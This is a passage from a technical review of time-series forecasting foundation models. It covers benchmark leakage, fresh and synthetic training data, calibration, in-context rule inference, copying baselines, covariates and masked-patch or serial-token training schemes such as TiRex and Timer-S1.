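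Meyer and colleagues illustrate the effect of shared events with an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. Rodrigo and Ortiz trained two models to forecast the metro's passenger numbers without giving either model any metro data. The first model trained on bus, road and train data up to the start of the test period, and its forecasts had an average error of 439. The second trained on the same series through the end of the test period, and its average error was 248, which is 43% lower.

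Nearly every training series in that experiment moved with the metro, which is unusual, so Meyer and colleagues also tried a case where a smaller share of the series was related to the test data. They trained small transformers on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX, and tested them on the American S&P 500 in 2020. The stock data stopped before the pandemic in one version and included the crash in the other. About 1,600 of the second version's 205,000 training readings came from the period that overlapped with the test. Up to 1 May 2020, its average error was 190 points, compared with 217 for the version without the crash, and it did better in eight of ten runs. After that date, the two versions were equally good.

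This result could also arise if the second version learned how market crashes usually unfold, which would help it forecast the next crash too. Testing both versions on a different crash would distinguish such general knowledge from memory of 2020. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect is unknown in full-sized models, whose training corpora are far more varied.

### Rules for a clean test

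Meyer and colleagues want benchmark designers, rather than model developers, to be responsible for preventing leakage. Developers could train on any data, but the test data would have to be new and come entirely from after the latest date in any compared model's training data. The date requirement addresses leakage from shared events and later periods as well as from copied data.

It would also make testing slow. If the newest model's training data ended in June 2026, a test in December could use only five monthly readings per series, from July to November. Slow series such as unemployment or commodity prices would take years to test, and every new model would move the starting date later.

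*Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) presents an audit framework for a different gap in zero-shot claims. A model with frozen weights can still draw on very different kinds of information, from three main sources: what a language model learned from text, what a forecasting model learned from pre-training on series, and an external store of series that a system searches while forecasting. Some of these systems retrieve past stretches similar to the current one, together with what happened next. If region A's summer is in the store, such a system can look up the end of the heat wave without having memorised anything.

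Kong and colleagues propose a checklist for developers to report the sources of information, how the model receives the series, what it outputs and how that output is scored, what else the model is given at forecast time, and how much computation it uses. They also want separate leaderboards for models that use only the target's history, systems that search a declared store, and systems that may use covariates or text. They ran no experiments, so the framework clarifies what a score means but doesn't show how many published scores would change. It also relies on developers knowing what is in their corpora, which the solar dataset shows they can easily get wrong.

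### Fifty fresh datasets

The TIME benchmark comes close to satisfying Meyer and colleagues' first rule. Qiao and colleagues looked for datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, searching government websites, companies, universities and competitions. A program then repaired timestamps, flagged series that were nearly constant or indistinguishable from random noise, and replaced extreme outliers. People made the final decisions with advice from the language model Gemini 3 Pro, because a flagged series can still be worth forecasting. They also matched each forecast horizon to how the forecast would be used. For example, forecasts of free parking spaces run up to a week ahead because drivers follow weekly routines.

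The table gives the scores of nine of the 12 models they tested, relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | Released | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | October 2025 | 0.662 | 0.556 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | October 2025 | 0.669 | 0.567 |
| TiRex | May 2025 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
| Toto 1.0 | May 2025 | 0.698 | 0.584 |
| Moirai 2.0 | August 2025 | 0.703 | 0.588 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | December 2024 | 0.718 | 0.620 |
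| Chronos-Bolt | November 2024 | 0.733 | 0.620 |
| Moirai 1.1 | June 2024 | 0.826 | 0.666 |
| TimesFM 1.0 | May 2024 | 0.788 | 0.689 |

All 12 models beat the baseline on average, and each new version beat the one before it. Chronos-2, TiRex and Moirai 2.0 ranked in that order, as they do on GIFT-Eval. If their GIFT-Eval scores came mostly from memorized test data, their order would probably change on fresh datasets.

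TIME does not satisfy the rule about dates, however. The data on COVID patients in European hospitals ends in 2023, one retailer's sales end in 2011, and most of the commodity production series are from the early and mid-20th century. The newest models may have trained on more data from the test periods than the older ones did, which could explain part of their lead. Qiao and colleagues also did not test models fitted to each dataset, so TIME shows that frozen models beat a simple forecasting method but not whether they match fitted models.

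The results for different kinds of series give some idea of what transfers, and they suggest that the better models are mainly better at continuing a regular pattern. On series with weak seasonal cycles, the models' MASE ranged only from 0.65 to 0.73, while on series with strong cycles it ranged from 0.57 for Chronos-2 to 0.85 for Moirai 1.1. A model can also have a low error and still miss important features of a series. On one series with sharp spikes, TimesFM 2.5 had a MASE of 0.66 without capturing the spikes, and Qiao and colleagues found that models often forecast a nearly flat line when a series is erratic.

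Toto 2.0 is stronger evidence of transfer between fields, because Khwaja and colleagues pre-trained it without any public datasets, yet it did well on weather, sales and traffic. GIFT-Eval still influenced the model indirectly, because the developers tuned its settings on GIFT-Eval's validation data. Toto 2.0's good results on TIME don't have that problem, although two of TIME's creators also worked on Toto 2.0.

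### Models trained only on invented series

Training without any real data rules out leakage. In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) trained several standard networks on about a billion series from a simulator called SarSim0. The simulator is based on SARIMA, a seasonal version of ARIMA in which each value depends on recent values, values from earlier seasons and random shocks.

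Picking SARIMA's coefficients at random usually produces useless series. In the simplest case,

x(t) = φ x(t−1) + noise

a shock of 1 grows to almost 14,000 after 100 steps if φ is 1.1, but fades to nearly nothing if φ is 0.9. When a value depends on many earlier ones, a set of numbers called poles plays the role of φ, and the shocks fade if every pole has a size below 1. SarSim0 therefore picks the poles first and calculates the coefficients from them.

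It then combines a fast series b with a slow one e, either by adding them or by letting the slow one change the size of the fast one's swings:

y(t) = (1 + ω e(t)) × b(t)

e is scaled to between −1 and 1, and ω is a random number between 0 and 1. For example, if b is a shop's hourly sales, ω is 0.3, and e is −1 on Sundays, then Sunday sales are 30% lower in every hour. Finally, the simulator adds bursts and spikes that tend to be larger when the series has high values.

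Oreshkin and colleagues tested the networks on GIFT-Eval and on M-Series, a set of more than 100,000 mostly business and economic series from past forecasting competitions. Only the GIFT-Eval scores are relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | What it learned from | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | M-Series MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | SarSim0 only | 0.573 | 0.837 | 0.877 |
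| PatchTST | each test dataset's training part | 0.587 | 0.848 | 1.613 |
| Chronos, small | SarSim0 only | 0.608 | 0.878 | 0.896 |
| Chronos, small | real and artificial series | 0.662 | 0.892 | 0.882 |
| Moirai, large | real series | 0.599 | 0.874 | 1.027 |
| AutoARIMA | each test series | 0.912 | 1.074 | 0.843 |

On GIFT-Eval, a network trained only on series simulated by SarSim0, with no real measurements, did slightly better than the same network trained on each dataset. It also beat AutoARIMA, which searches for the best ARIMA model for each series, even though SarSim0 uses the same family of formulas. This may be because AutoARIMA must estimate everything from a single noisy history, while the network has learned from a billion examples which continuations are likely. On the M-Series, which are shorter and more regular, AutoARIMA had the lowest MASE.

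Accuracy depends on how the synthetic series are generated. The same PatchTST network had a CRPS of 0.702 when trained on the synthetic series from Chronos's training data, and 1.060, worse than the seasonal naive forecast, when trained on series from an older generator. In a shorter training run, leaving out the step that combines fast and slow series raised the CRPS from 0.576 to 0.647. Much of the useful knowledge therefore came from the simulator's designers, who knew that real activity has daily cycles inside weekly ones.

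These results are strong evidence that zero-shot accuracy is not just memory. In Wen and colleagues' comparison of training mixtures, which used a different generator, artificial series alone gave about four-fifths of the full mixture's improvement over the seasonal naive forecast. But the transfer is also more modest than in language, because a model trained only on artificial series has learned how cycles, trends and bursts continue, but nothing about hospitals or power grids. Oreshkin and colleagues found that SarSim0 rarely produces sudden lasting shifts or isolated outages, which are common in real series, so real data probably helps partly by supplying them.

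### Forecasts of newly collected data

In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) tested six frozen models in September on two recent datasets and one familiar one. The recent ones are two hours of second-by-second vehicle counts at a Romanian junction and 17 months of hourly electricity data for Poland from 2024 and 2025. The familiar one is the daily price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They measured accuracy with a symmetric percentage error, which divides each miss by the average size of the forecast and the outcome.

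| Data and horizon | Best frozen models | ARIMA | Other simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 10 seconds | 17% | 22% | 32% (average of the history) |
| Traffic, 30 minutes | 28% | over 65% | over 35% (average of the history) |
| Polish electricity, 12 hours | 3.9% | 14% | 13% (average of the history) |
| Polish electricity, 4 weeks | 6.4% | 19% | – |
| S&P 500 fund, 1 day | 0.80% | – | 0.79% (last price plus drift) |
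| S&P 500 fund, 252 days | 8.3% | 9.7% | 9.7% (last price plus drift) |

The gains on traffic and electricity are large, and the models can't have memorised data this recent unless their corpora were updated very late. But the baselines were weak. None of the simple rules repeats the load from the same hour yesterday, the obvious way to forecast electricity, so much of the gap on the Polish data could come from recognising a daily cycle. Michael and colleagues also gave their target-trained PatchTST only one layer and one attention head. On traffic, its error rose from 31.5% to 52% as they gave it more history, which is a sign of overfitting. The comparison also uses only three datasets, and Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which picking just four test datasets was enough to make 46% of the models look like the best.

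The study's more useful results are about uncertainty. Each model gave a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time, so 20% of outcomes should fall outside it. For the half-hour traffic forecasts, 93% fell outside TimesFM's range and 76% outside Moirai 2.0's, although both models were almost perfectly calibrated at 10 seconds. Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 percentage points of the 20% target at every traffic horizon, and Toto was 7 points off at the longest. On the Polish data, about 65% of outcomes fell outside Sundial's range. A grid operator who set reserves by that range would run short far more often than planned, even though Sundial's 12-hour point forecasts were among the best.

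Michael and colleagues attribute the overly narrow forecast ranges to models that take patches as input. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chronos-2 and TiRex also take patches as input (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026, *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*). Feeding predictions back into the model may matter more. If a model continues from its own median forecast as though it were a real reading, it discards the forecast's uncertainty. TiRex avoids this by treating the future as missing values to fill in. But Moirai 2.0 continues from several quantiles to preserve the uncertainty, and its ranges were still far too narrow.

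### Where little transfers

The models' weakness is clearest in finance. No model beat a one-day-ahead forecast of the last price plus drift on the S&P 500 fund. In TIME's data on four cryptocurrencies, Chronos-2's error (MASE) was 0.99 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, and TimesFM 2.5's was 1.04 times.

*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* tested whether forecasts could at least rank shares, by simulating portfolios that buy the shares with the best forecasts and bet against those with the worst. Across eight settings, the ratio of return to volatility ranged from −3.99 to 2.92 for Chronos and was always negative for TimesFM, with a low of −4.16. Random forecasts would give ratios near zero, so losses this consistent suggest that the models had learned a pattern from other fields that was wrong for these shares, such as expecting a recent rise to continue.

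Financial data may contain almost nothing to predict, so poor accuracy there doesn't always mean that transfer has failed. Epidemics are a better test, since infections follow patterns. On TIME's daily counts of COVID patients in hospital, TiRex's MASE was 18% below the seasonal naive forecast's, but three of the 12 models did worse than that baseline. On the weekly counts, four did worse, and one of them had an error 44% above the baseline's. The counts end in November 2023, before any of these models came out, so the models could have trained on data from the same pandemic.

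## How a frozen model adapts to a new series, and where it fails

A frozen model can learn about a new series only from the history in its input. Language models similarly get better at a task after reading a few examples of it, as GPT-3 did with trivia questions. Researchers call this in-context learning. A time series comes without worked examples, but its history shows how earlier readings led to later ones, so a model could use it to infer the rule the series follows.

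### Opposite rules behind the same recent readings

Dai, Liu and colleagues tested this with their pairs of series that share the same last 96 readings but follow opposite rules. For example, each reading might be 0.3 times the previous one plus noise in one series, and −0.3 times the previous one plus noise in the other. If the latest reading is 1.5, the best forecast is 0.45 for the first series and −0.45 for the second, and a model can tell which is right only from the readings before the shared 96.

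The pairs followed three kinds of rule. A reading depended on the previous reading, on the one eight steps earlier, or only on whether the previous reading was above or below zero. Every series had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so neither could be used to identify the rule. Each forecast's score measures how far it was from the value that the true rule predicts before noise. A perfect forecast scores 0, and repeating the last value scores 1.

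| Reading depends on | Model | Error, 96 readings | Error, 2,048 readings | Response to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous reading | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.324 | 0.127 | 81% |
| Previous reading | Chronos-2 | 0.333 | 0.130 | 67% |
| Reading eight steps earlier | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.333 | 0.160 | 74% |
| Reading eight steps earlier | Chronos-2 | 0.344 | 0.264 | 13% |
| Sign of previous reading | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.373 | 0.229 | 45% |
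| Sign of previous reading | Chronos-2 | 0.373 | 0.252 | 37% |

The last column shows how far the forecast moves when the rule flips, as a share of how far it should move. For the first rule, always forecasting zero would give an error of 0.30. The models do slightly worse than that with 96 readings and much better with 2,048. Chronos-2 hardly picks up the eight-step rule, and its error of 0.264 is only a little below the roughly 0.29 from always forecasting zero.

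A shortage of evidence does not explain the remaining error. Even if the multiplier is only 0.15, each extra reading typically raises the odds in favour of the correct rule by about 4.7%, which compounds to roughly 200 million to one over 416 extra readings. The program that only had to choose between the two candidate rules therefore made almost no errors with 512 readings. TimesFM and Chronos-2 have a harder task because they are not given the candidates.

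Dai, Liu and colleagues also work out how much an ideal forecaster would gain from history. With one unknown coefficient in the rule, the expected squared error is

V(L) = σ² + a/(1 + bL)

With L past readings, the error is σ² + a/(1 + bL), where σ² is the noise, a is the extra error from not knowing the coefficient, and b measures how much each reading reveals about the coefficient. If σ² is 1, a is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the error falls from 1.5 with no history to 1.25 after 100 readings, 1.045 after 1,000 and 1.005 after 10,000. The gains fade because more history reduces uncertainty about the coefficient but not the noise. But the formula describes a good statistical method, and a neural network may do something quite different.

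### Moving a rule from one series to another

To find out whether TimesFM 2.5 represents the rule internally, Dai, Liu and colleagues used activation patching. In this method, researchers change some of a network's intermediate vectors during a forecast and see how the output changes. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took four other series with the same rule, called donors, with 512 readings each.
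2. They ran the model twice on each donor, once with all 512 readings and once with only the last 96.
3. They recorded the vectors for the last three patches after the sixth layer. They subtracted the short run's vectors from the long run's and averaged the differences over the four donors.
4. They added this average difference to the model's vectors for a new series, of which it had only 96 readings.

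Both runs on a donor include its last 96 readings, so the difference between them reflects what the longer history added. If the longer history added the rule in a reusable form, that should help with the new series too. The error on the new series fell from 0.278 to 0.257, or 7.5%. Giving the model the new series' own 512 readings lowered the error to 0.208, so the donors provided about 30% of the improvement that its real history did.

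In a second experiment, the model received all 512 readings of the new series, but the researchers replaced its vectors at the same place with those from a run on 96 readings. This raised the error from 0.208 to 0.258. Adding the donors' difference then lowered it to 0.237, reversing 42% of the increase.

The controls help to show what the donors contributed:

| What the researchers added | Error with 96 readings | Error after erasing |
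|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.278 | 0.258 |
| Difference from donors with the same rule | 0.257 | 0.237 |
| Difference from donors with the opposite rule | 0.303 | 0.292 |
| Difference from same-rule donors with shuffled histories | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Random change of the same size | 0.315 | 0.295 |

Donors with the opposite rule made the forecasts worse, so the added vectors do carry information about the rule. They also carry something else that helps, since shuffling a donor's earlier readings destroys the rule, yet shuffled donors still gave about half of the gain in the first experiment and a third in the second. This may be because a long stretch of noise moves the model's forecasts closer to zero, which would help here. On the first kind of rule, TimesFM still scored worse after the addition than always forecasting zero would have (0.242 against 0.225).

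The evidence for Chronos-2 is weaker. The donors' difference did not improve its forecasts from 96 readings. In the second experiment it lowered the error by 6%, but donors with the opposite rule lowered it half as much. Donors with the matching rule still did better than those with the opposite rule under every condition, so Chronos-2 probably represents the rule too, in a form that is harder to transfer to another series.

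### The same history, stored in the weights

A model trained on the target series stores what it learns about that series in its weights. Dai, Liu and colleagues checked this by training small models on opposite rules and swapping their weights. In all 54 comparisons, the forecasts moved towards the rule the new weights had been trained on. A target-trained model can therefore apply a rule long after its training data is gone, while a frozen model has to infer the rule again for every forecast.

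In a comparison on 23 real forecasting tasks, the frozen models remained more accurate on average than PatchTST and DLinear when given the same history. PatchTST narrowed the gap as the history grew, so it might win with a longer record. DLinear was further behind. Its error fell from 1.042 times that of the seasonal naive forecast with 1,024 readings to 0.931 times with 8,192.

That comparison gave both small models only the latest 96 values. In a follow-up, Dai, Liu and colleagues gave them 512. PatchTST, trained on 8,192 values, had an error of 0.849 with the longer input and 0.914 with the shorter one. Input length affected frozen TimesFM 2.5 far more. Its error was 0.804 with 512 values, but with 96 it rose to 1.043, worse than the seasonal naive forecast.

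Fine-tuning combines the two approaches, because a model starts from its pre-trained weights and then trains on the target series. It lowered TimesFM's average error from 0.923 to 0.788:

| Readings per forecast | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.043 | 0.826 | 21% |
| 512 | 0.804 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Average of the two | 0.923 | 0.788 | 15% |

Most of the gain comes from the short input, where the new weights supply information that the input lacks. With a long history, TimesFM's gain should be closer to the 7%.

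Laglil and colleagues found even smaller gains when they fine-tuned Chronos-2 on the GIFT-Eval datasets. Their best method, LoRA, keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to them. It lowered an approximation of CRPS by 2% on medium-sized datasets and 3% on large ones. On small datasets every method made the forecasts worse, and updating all the weights raised the error by 36%. Laglil and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset, whereas Dai, Liu and colleagues kept the original TimesFM whenever further training did not help on validation data. Chronos-2 had also already trained on part of GIFT-Eval's training data, so it had less left to learn.

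### Copying the closest match

A simpler explanation for why forecasts improve with a longer history is that a longer record is more likely to contain a stretch that resembles the present, and a model can copy what came next. Chronos often does this. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turned this copying into a forecasting method that needs no training. The method finds the earlier stretch closest to the last few readings and copies the readings that followed it.

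For example, suppose the history is 3, 7, 9, 4, 1, 5, 8, 6, 2, 3, 8 and the method matches two readings at a time. The last pair is (3, 8), and the closest earlier pair is (3, 7), so the forecast is 9, 4, 1, 5 and so on. This is much like a seasonal naive forecast with a new season length each time.

Zhang and Gilpin tested the method on 135 simulated chaotic systems, using 512 past readings. It had a lower error than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Time-MoE and Moirai 2.0. It even beat DynaMix, which was pre-trained on chaotic systems. Chronos, the best of the transformers, needed about a million times as much computation as copying. They also tried four harder systems, and the table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps for some of the models.

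| System | Copying | Chronos | TimesFM 2.0 | Moirai 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| Coupled electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 0.213 |
| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.624 | 0.004 |

Errors on turbulence and heart recordings vary so much between trials that small gaps mean little. But on the oscillators, TimesFM does 150 times worse than copying, which is a clear failure. Zhang and Gilpin found that forecasts from TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt often drift towards the mean when they should keep oscillating.

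Copying also produces a scaling law of its own. The distance to the closest match, and with it the error one step ahead, shrinks in proportion to

L^(−1/d)

where L is the length of the history and d is the fractal dimension of the set of states that the system visits. If d is 2, halving the error takes four times as much history, and if d is 3, it takes eight times as much. Across the chaotic systems, the measured exponents had a correlation of about 0.85 with the predicted ones. A smooth fall in error as the history grows is therefore no proof that a model has inferred a rule.

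The series with opposite rules are a better test because they are mostly noise. When each reading is 0.3 times the last one plus noise, the noise accounts for 91% of the variance. Whatever followed the closest match includes the noise of that moment, so copying it would score about 0.95 on the scale where TimesFM scored 0.127. TimesFM must have combined evidence from many earlier moments. Attention outputs a weighted average, so it can copy one match by putting nearly all the weight on it, or average out the noise by spreading the weight over many.

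Copying therefore explains much of the forecasting skill on clean, repetitive systems and much less on noisy ones. Zhang and Gilpin do not suggest replacing forecasting models with copying, which assumes that the series keeps behaving as it did before. They also found that Chronos beat copying when the history was short, perhaps by continuing local trends.

*Noise Titration* (2026) examines what happens when that assumption fails by testing newer models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on chaotic systems. A trained model called FERN had errors 10 to 100 times smaller than theirs, and the pre-trained models got even worse when the system's parameters drifted or switched. The gap was much smaller on series that were not chaotic. These results are consistent with copying, as the paper notes, but a model that had inferred one fixed rule from the whole history would also fail when the rule changed.

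### Simple patterns that current models miss

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SimpleTimeBench, a set of artificial series for which the ideal forecast is known. It covers 28 kinds of series, including straight lines, waves and random walks. Chronos-2 and the original versions of Moirai and Toto had to forecast the next 48 readings of a series from the previous 208.

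Chronos-2 did well on many of these series. On straight lines, its error was about 1% of the error from always forecasting the past average, and on a regular sawtooth wave it was 3%. It had more trouble when the pattern was changing. On exponential growth, the real series moved nearly twice as much from step to step as the forecast did. On a wave whose frequency kept changing, Chronos-2 did slightly worse than always forecasting the past average.

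Ghoroghchian and colleagues consider these patterns trivial, since a simple regression can continue an exponential curve. But exponential growth in sales or infections rarely lasts, so a model trained on real series can reasonably forecast a slowdown. Qiao and colleagues found that on the real series in TIME, most models beat the seasonal naive forecast by more when the trend was strong and close to linear. That baseline ignores trends, so it's easy to beat on such series, but the result still suggests that ordinary trends aren't a general weakness.

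The more worrying failure is that Chronos-2 made almost no use of a leading indicator, a covariate that moves before the target does. In this test, the covariate was an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so its last 48 readings were the correct forecast. On random walks, adding the covariate only reduced Chronos-2's error from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value.

Chronos-2 can use a covariate whose future values are known. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave it the target's own future values as a covariate, aligned to the same time steps, it reproduced them almost perfectly. It has difficulty when those values are shifted in time. Some of its layers combine different series at the same time step and others combine different time steps of one series, so it has to use both kinds to find an answer 48 steps earlier in another series.

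Extra series could also make forecasts worse. When the models forecast a random walk, adding a second, unrelated random walk raised Moirai's error from 1.07 to 4.75 times the error from repeating the last value, and Toto's from 1.09 to 4.63 times.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues repeated the test with real water flow in the Delaware River, where a rise at one gauge reaches another about 14 hours later. They compared Chronos-2 with an 840-parameter DLinear trained on the river's data. Adding the upstream gauge lowered DLinear's error (MASE) from 8.82 to 6.69 and Chronos-2's from 7.16 to 6.74. That left the two almost level, though DLinear followed the peaks better. In an artificial test with Nvidia's share price, where the covariate revealed the price 16 days ahead, DLinear's error fell by 62% and Chronos-2's by 6%. DLinear had been trained on the relationship, whereas Chronos-2 had to infer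 it from its input.

Fine-tuning shows that Chronos-2's design does not rule these skills out. Training it on exponential curves alone cut its error on them by more than half. Training it on leading indicators alone cut its typical error from 0.73 to 0.54 times that of repeating the last value, and it was still improving when training stopped. But when it was trained on all the patterns together, the typical gain by the same measure was only 1.4%, and it improved on some patterns at the expense of others.

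Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture cannot hold all these skills at once. That is possible, but their evidence comes from one model and one set of training settings. Fifteen of the 28 kinds of series are unpredictable from their own past, and the errors on those may have dominated the loss. A larger Chronos-2, trained on a different mix of the same series, would be a fairer test of capacity.

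### How this compares with language models

Copying is important in language models too. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how a small transformer does this with two attention heads in different layers. The first marks each token with the one before it, so C is marked as coming after B. The second, called an induction head, uses the latest B to find the token with that mark, C, and predicts it. Induction heads appear suddenly during training, around when in-context learning improves, and removing them from small models makes in-context learning worse.

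Zhang and Gilpin point out that their method does the same thing with several readings at a time. They suggest this is why a language model trained only on text can continue a series of numbers.

In language, too, in-context learning involves more than copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small language models it tested. Removing the strongest head clearly reduced in-context copying in three models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the same layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, did at least as much damage.

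The larger difference is that a few examples in the context can give a language model a new task, such as translating, sorting reviews or applying a rule that somebody has just invented. A forecasting model's task is always to continue the series, and the history only helps it work out what kind of series it is. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) calls this generative process identification and distinguishes it from in-context learning, where a model adapts to a new task from examples.

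By that stricter definition, most time series models don't learn in context. According to *In-context Pre-trained Time-Series Foundation Models adapt to Unseen Tasks* (2026), no earlier time series model could take on a new kind of task without fine-tuning. Developers are now training time series models directly for this ability, which language models acquired without anyone intending it. In *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks*, Saha and Shmakov (2026) trained a model, iAmTime, on prompts containing example inputs with their correct outputs. They report better forecasts than strong existing models, and competitive or better results on four other tasks.

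## Whether next-token prediction is the part that matters

GPT-style models train on next-token prediction and also use it to generate text, one token at a time. The first large forecasting models used it in both ways. By 2026, most leading developers had altered the training task and stopped generating forecasts one token at a time.

### Sixteen passes for one forecast

Toto 1.0, Datadog's 2025 model, works in patches of 64 steps and predicts one patch per pass. To forecast 1,024 steps, it first forecasts steps 1 to 64 from the history, then forecasts steps 65 to 128 with those values appended to the input, and so on. This takes 1,024 / 64 = 16 passes, which must run in sequence because each one uses the forecasts from the passes before it. In the last pass, the latest 960 values in the input are the model's own forecasts.

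Small errors can compound from one patch to the next. Suppose a server's load is steady at 100, and the model is biased to predict each patch 1% above the previous one. The first predicted patch is 101, and the sixteenth is 100 × 1.01^16, or about 117.

Feeding forecasts back can enlarge a model's errors, though it isn't harmful in itself. In the earlier example where each reading is 0.9 times the last one plus noise, applying the rule ten times gives 0.349 times the latest reading, which is the best possible forecast ten steps ahead. A model that has learned 0.92 instead of 0.9 gets 0.434 times the latest reading, so its avoidable error grows from 0.02 times that reading after one step to 0.086 times after ten.

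The model's input also differs between training and use. In training it consists of real readings, but in a long forecast it increasingly consists of the model's own median or mean predictions, which are smoother than real data. A language model has the same mismatch in principle, but the tokens it picks are ordinary words, so its input still looks like text.

### Longer output patches

TimesFM's 128-step output patches were an early attempt to reduce the number of passes through the model. Das and colleagues tested this by forecasting 512 steps of electricity-transformer readings with output patches of different lengths. Going from 8 steps to 128 cuts the number of passes from 64 to four, and the average error fell with each increase in patch length. Longer patches also change the training task, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from feeding back fewer forecasts.

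Output patches can't grow indefinitely, because many monthly and yearly series have fewer than 128 readings and can't fill an output patch of that length. Das and colleagues would have preferred to predict the whole horizon at once, but a general model has to be trained before anyone knows how far ahead a user will want to forecast.

### Filling in blanks

*TiRex* (Auer, Podest and colleagues, 2025) gets around this with contiguous patch masking. During training, the program replaces runs of neighbouring patches with blanks, and the model has to predict the missing patches. At forecast time, the program adds enough blanks to cover the horizon, and the model fills them in.

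The table shows how this works in a causal model, as *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The program has hidden patches 4 and 5.

| Position | Input | Patch to predict | Patches ahead of the last visible one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | readings | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | readings | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | readings | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | blank | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | blank | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | readings | 7 | 1 |

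Where the input is visible, the task is ordinary next-patch prediction. The blanks also make the model forecast further ahead. Without them, the method would be the same as GPT's except for the kind of token and the loss.

Developers vary the length and number of the gaps. *HART* (2026) describes a model that combines attention with recurrent layers. Its training program draws the number and length of gaps at random for each sample, and neighbouring gaps can merge into a longer one. TiRex uses gaps of up to five patches. Khwaja and colleagues ran a search on a small model and found that Toto 2.0 did best with gaps of up to 16 patches, or 512 steps.

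The best evidence that long gaps matter comes from Wen and colleagues, who changed only the masking in PatchTST-FM. Its CRPS on GIFT-Eval was 0.514 with single hidden patches scattered through the series, 0.482 with blocks of four, and 0.480 with blocks of eight. The 7% improvement from single patches to blocks of eight was larger than the 4% they got from quadrupling the context. The share of the series they hid made almost no difference. A single missing patch is easy to predict from its neighbours, whereas filling a long gap requires learning how the series behaves. The training data overlapped with part of the benchmark, but equally in all of these runs.

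The method also saves time. Every Toto 2.0 model takes less time than Toto 1.0 to forecast 1,024 steps, even the largest, which has 16 times as many parameters. Jain and Sen adopted the method in TimesFM-3 partly for the same reason.

On artificial signals, Khwaja and colleagues found that single-pass forecasts generally stayed stable up to about 768 steps. For longer forecasts, Toto 2.0 can still feed its output back in, forecasting one block at a time and treating the median forecast for each block as known before it starts the next. The 8,192-step forecasts of summed waves described earlier used this method.

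Petralia and colleagues point out another drawback. Training a forecast three patches ahead requires hiding two patches, which then stay hidden from every later forecast in the same window. Timestral therefore gives each patch two tokens, one holding its readings and one blank. The blank tokens can use the readings before their block, but the tokens with readings never use the blanks. A patch can then be a target for one forecast and history for the next. This design roughly doubles the number of tokens in training and lets the model forecast up to 1,024 steps in one pass. Timestral leads the main benchmarks, but its training data and handling of covariates are also new, so its scores don't show how much the two-token design contributes.

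### What a single pass leaves out

Most single-pass models output separate quantiles for each future step, which don't show how the steps depend on one another. Suppose a shop sells either 50 or 150 units a day, with equal chances. If both days in a two-day period always have the same sales, the total is 100 or 300. If busy and quiet days alternate, the total is always 200. The quantiles for each day are the same in both cases, but a manager ordering stock for two days needs to know which case applies.

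A model that samples whole paths one step at a time, as Chronos does, can answer this, but it needs many passes for each path and many paths for each forecast. Benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval score every step separately, so producing realistic paths doesn't in itself improve a model's score. In language, the dependence between tokens is essential, because words that are each likely on their own could easily form a nonsensical sentence. This is probably a large part of why generating one token at a time has lasted longer in language than in forecasting.

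### Timer-S1 and serial-token prediction

In *Timer-S1*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), from the Tsinghua group behind Timer and ByteDance, argue that single-pass models also leave out the serial nature of forecasting. What happens at step 100 depends on step 99, so a distant forecast should need more computation than a near one. Next-token prediction provides the extra computation, but it is slow and feeds errors into later predictions. The paper's alternative, serial-token prediction, moves the extra steps inside the network.

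Timer-S1 starts with 24 transformer blocks, which predict the next patch of 16 readings in the usual way. Each of the 16 blocks after them combines the previous block's output with the original vector for the input patch and predicts one patch further ahead. The prediction for the nearest future patch passes through 24 blocks, the next through 25, and the seventeenth through 40. One pass covers 17 × 16 = 272 readings, and the program can stop early if the horizon is short.

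The model has 8.3 billion parameters, but a router picks two of 32 sub-networks in each block for each patch, so only 0.75 billion are active at a time. It trained on about a trillion readings in three stages:

| Stage | What changed | GIFT-Eval MASE | GIFT-Eval CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | all horizons count equally | 0.728 | 0.512 |
| Continued pre-training | near horizons count more, and short-term datasets join the mix | 0.706 | 0.496 |
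| Longer context | from 2,880 readings to 11,520 | 0.693 | 0.485 |

In the second stage, the loss for the jth extra block has a weight of 1/√j, so the sixteenth counts a quarter as much as the first. The reasoning is that distant forecasts build on near ones.

Liu and colleagues compared Timer with versions of it trained in other ways. One of these, the multi-token version, predicts all 272 readings from one output vector.

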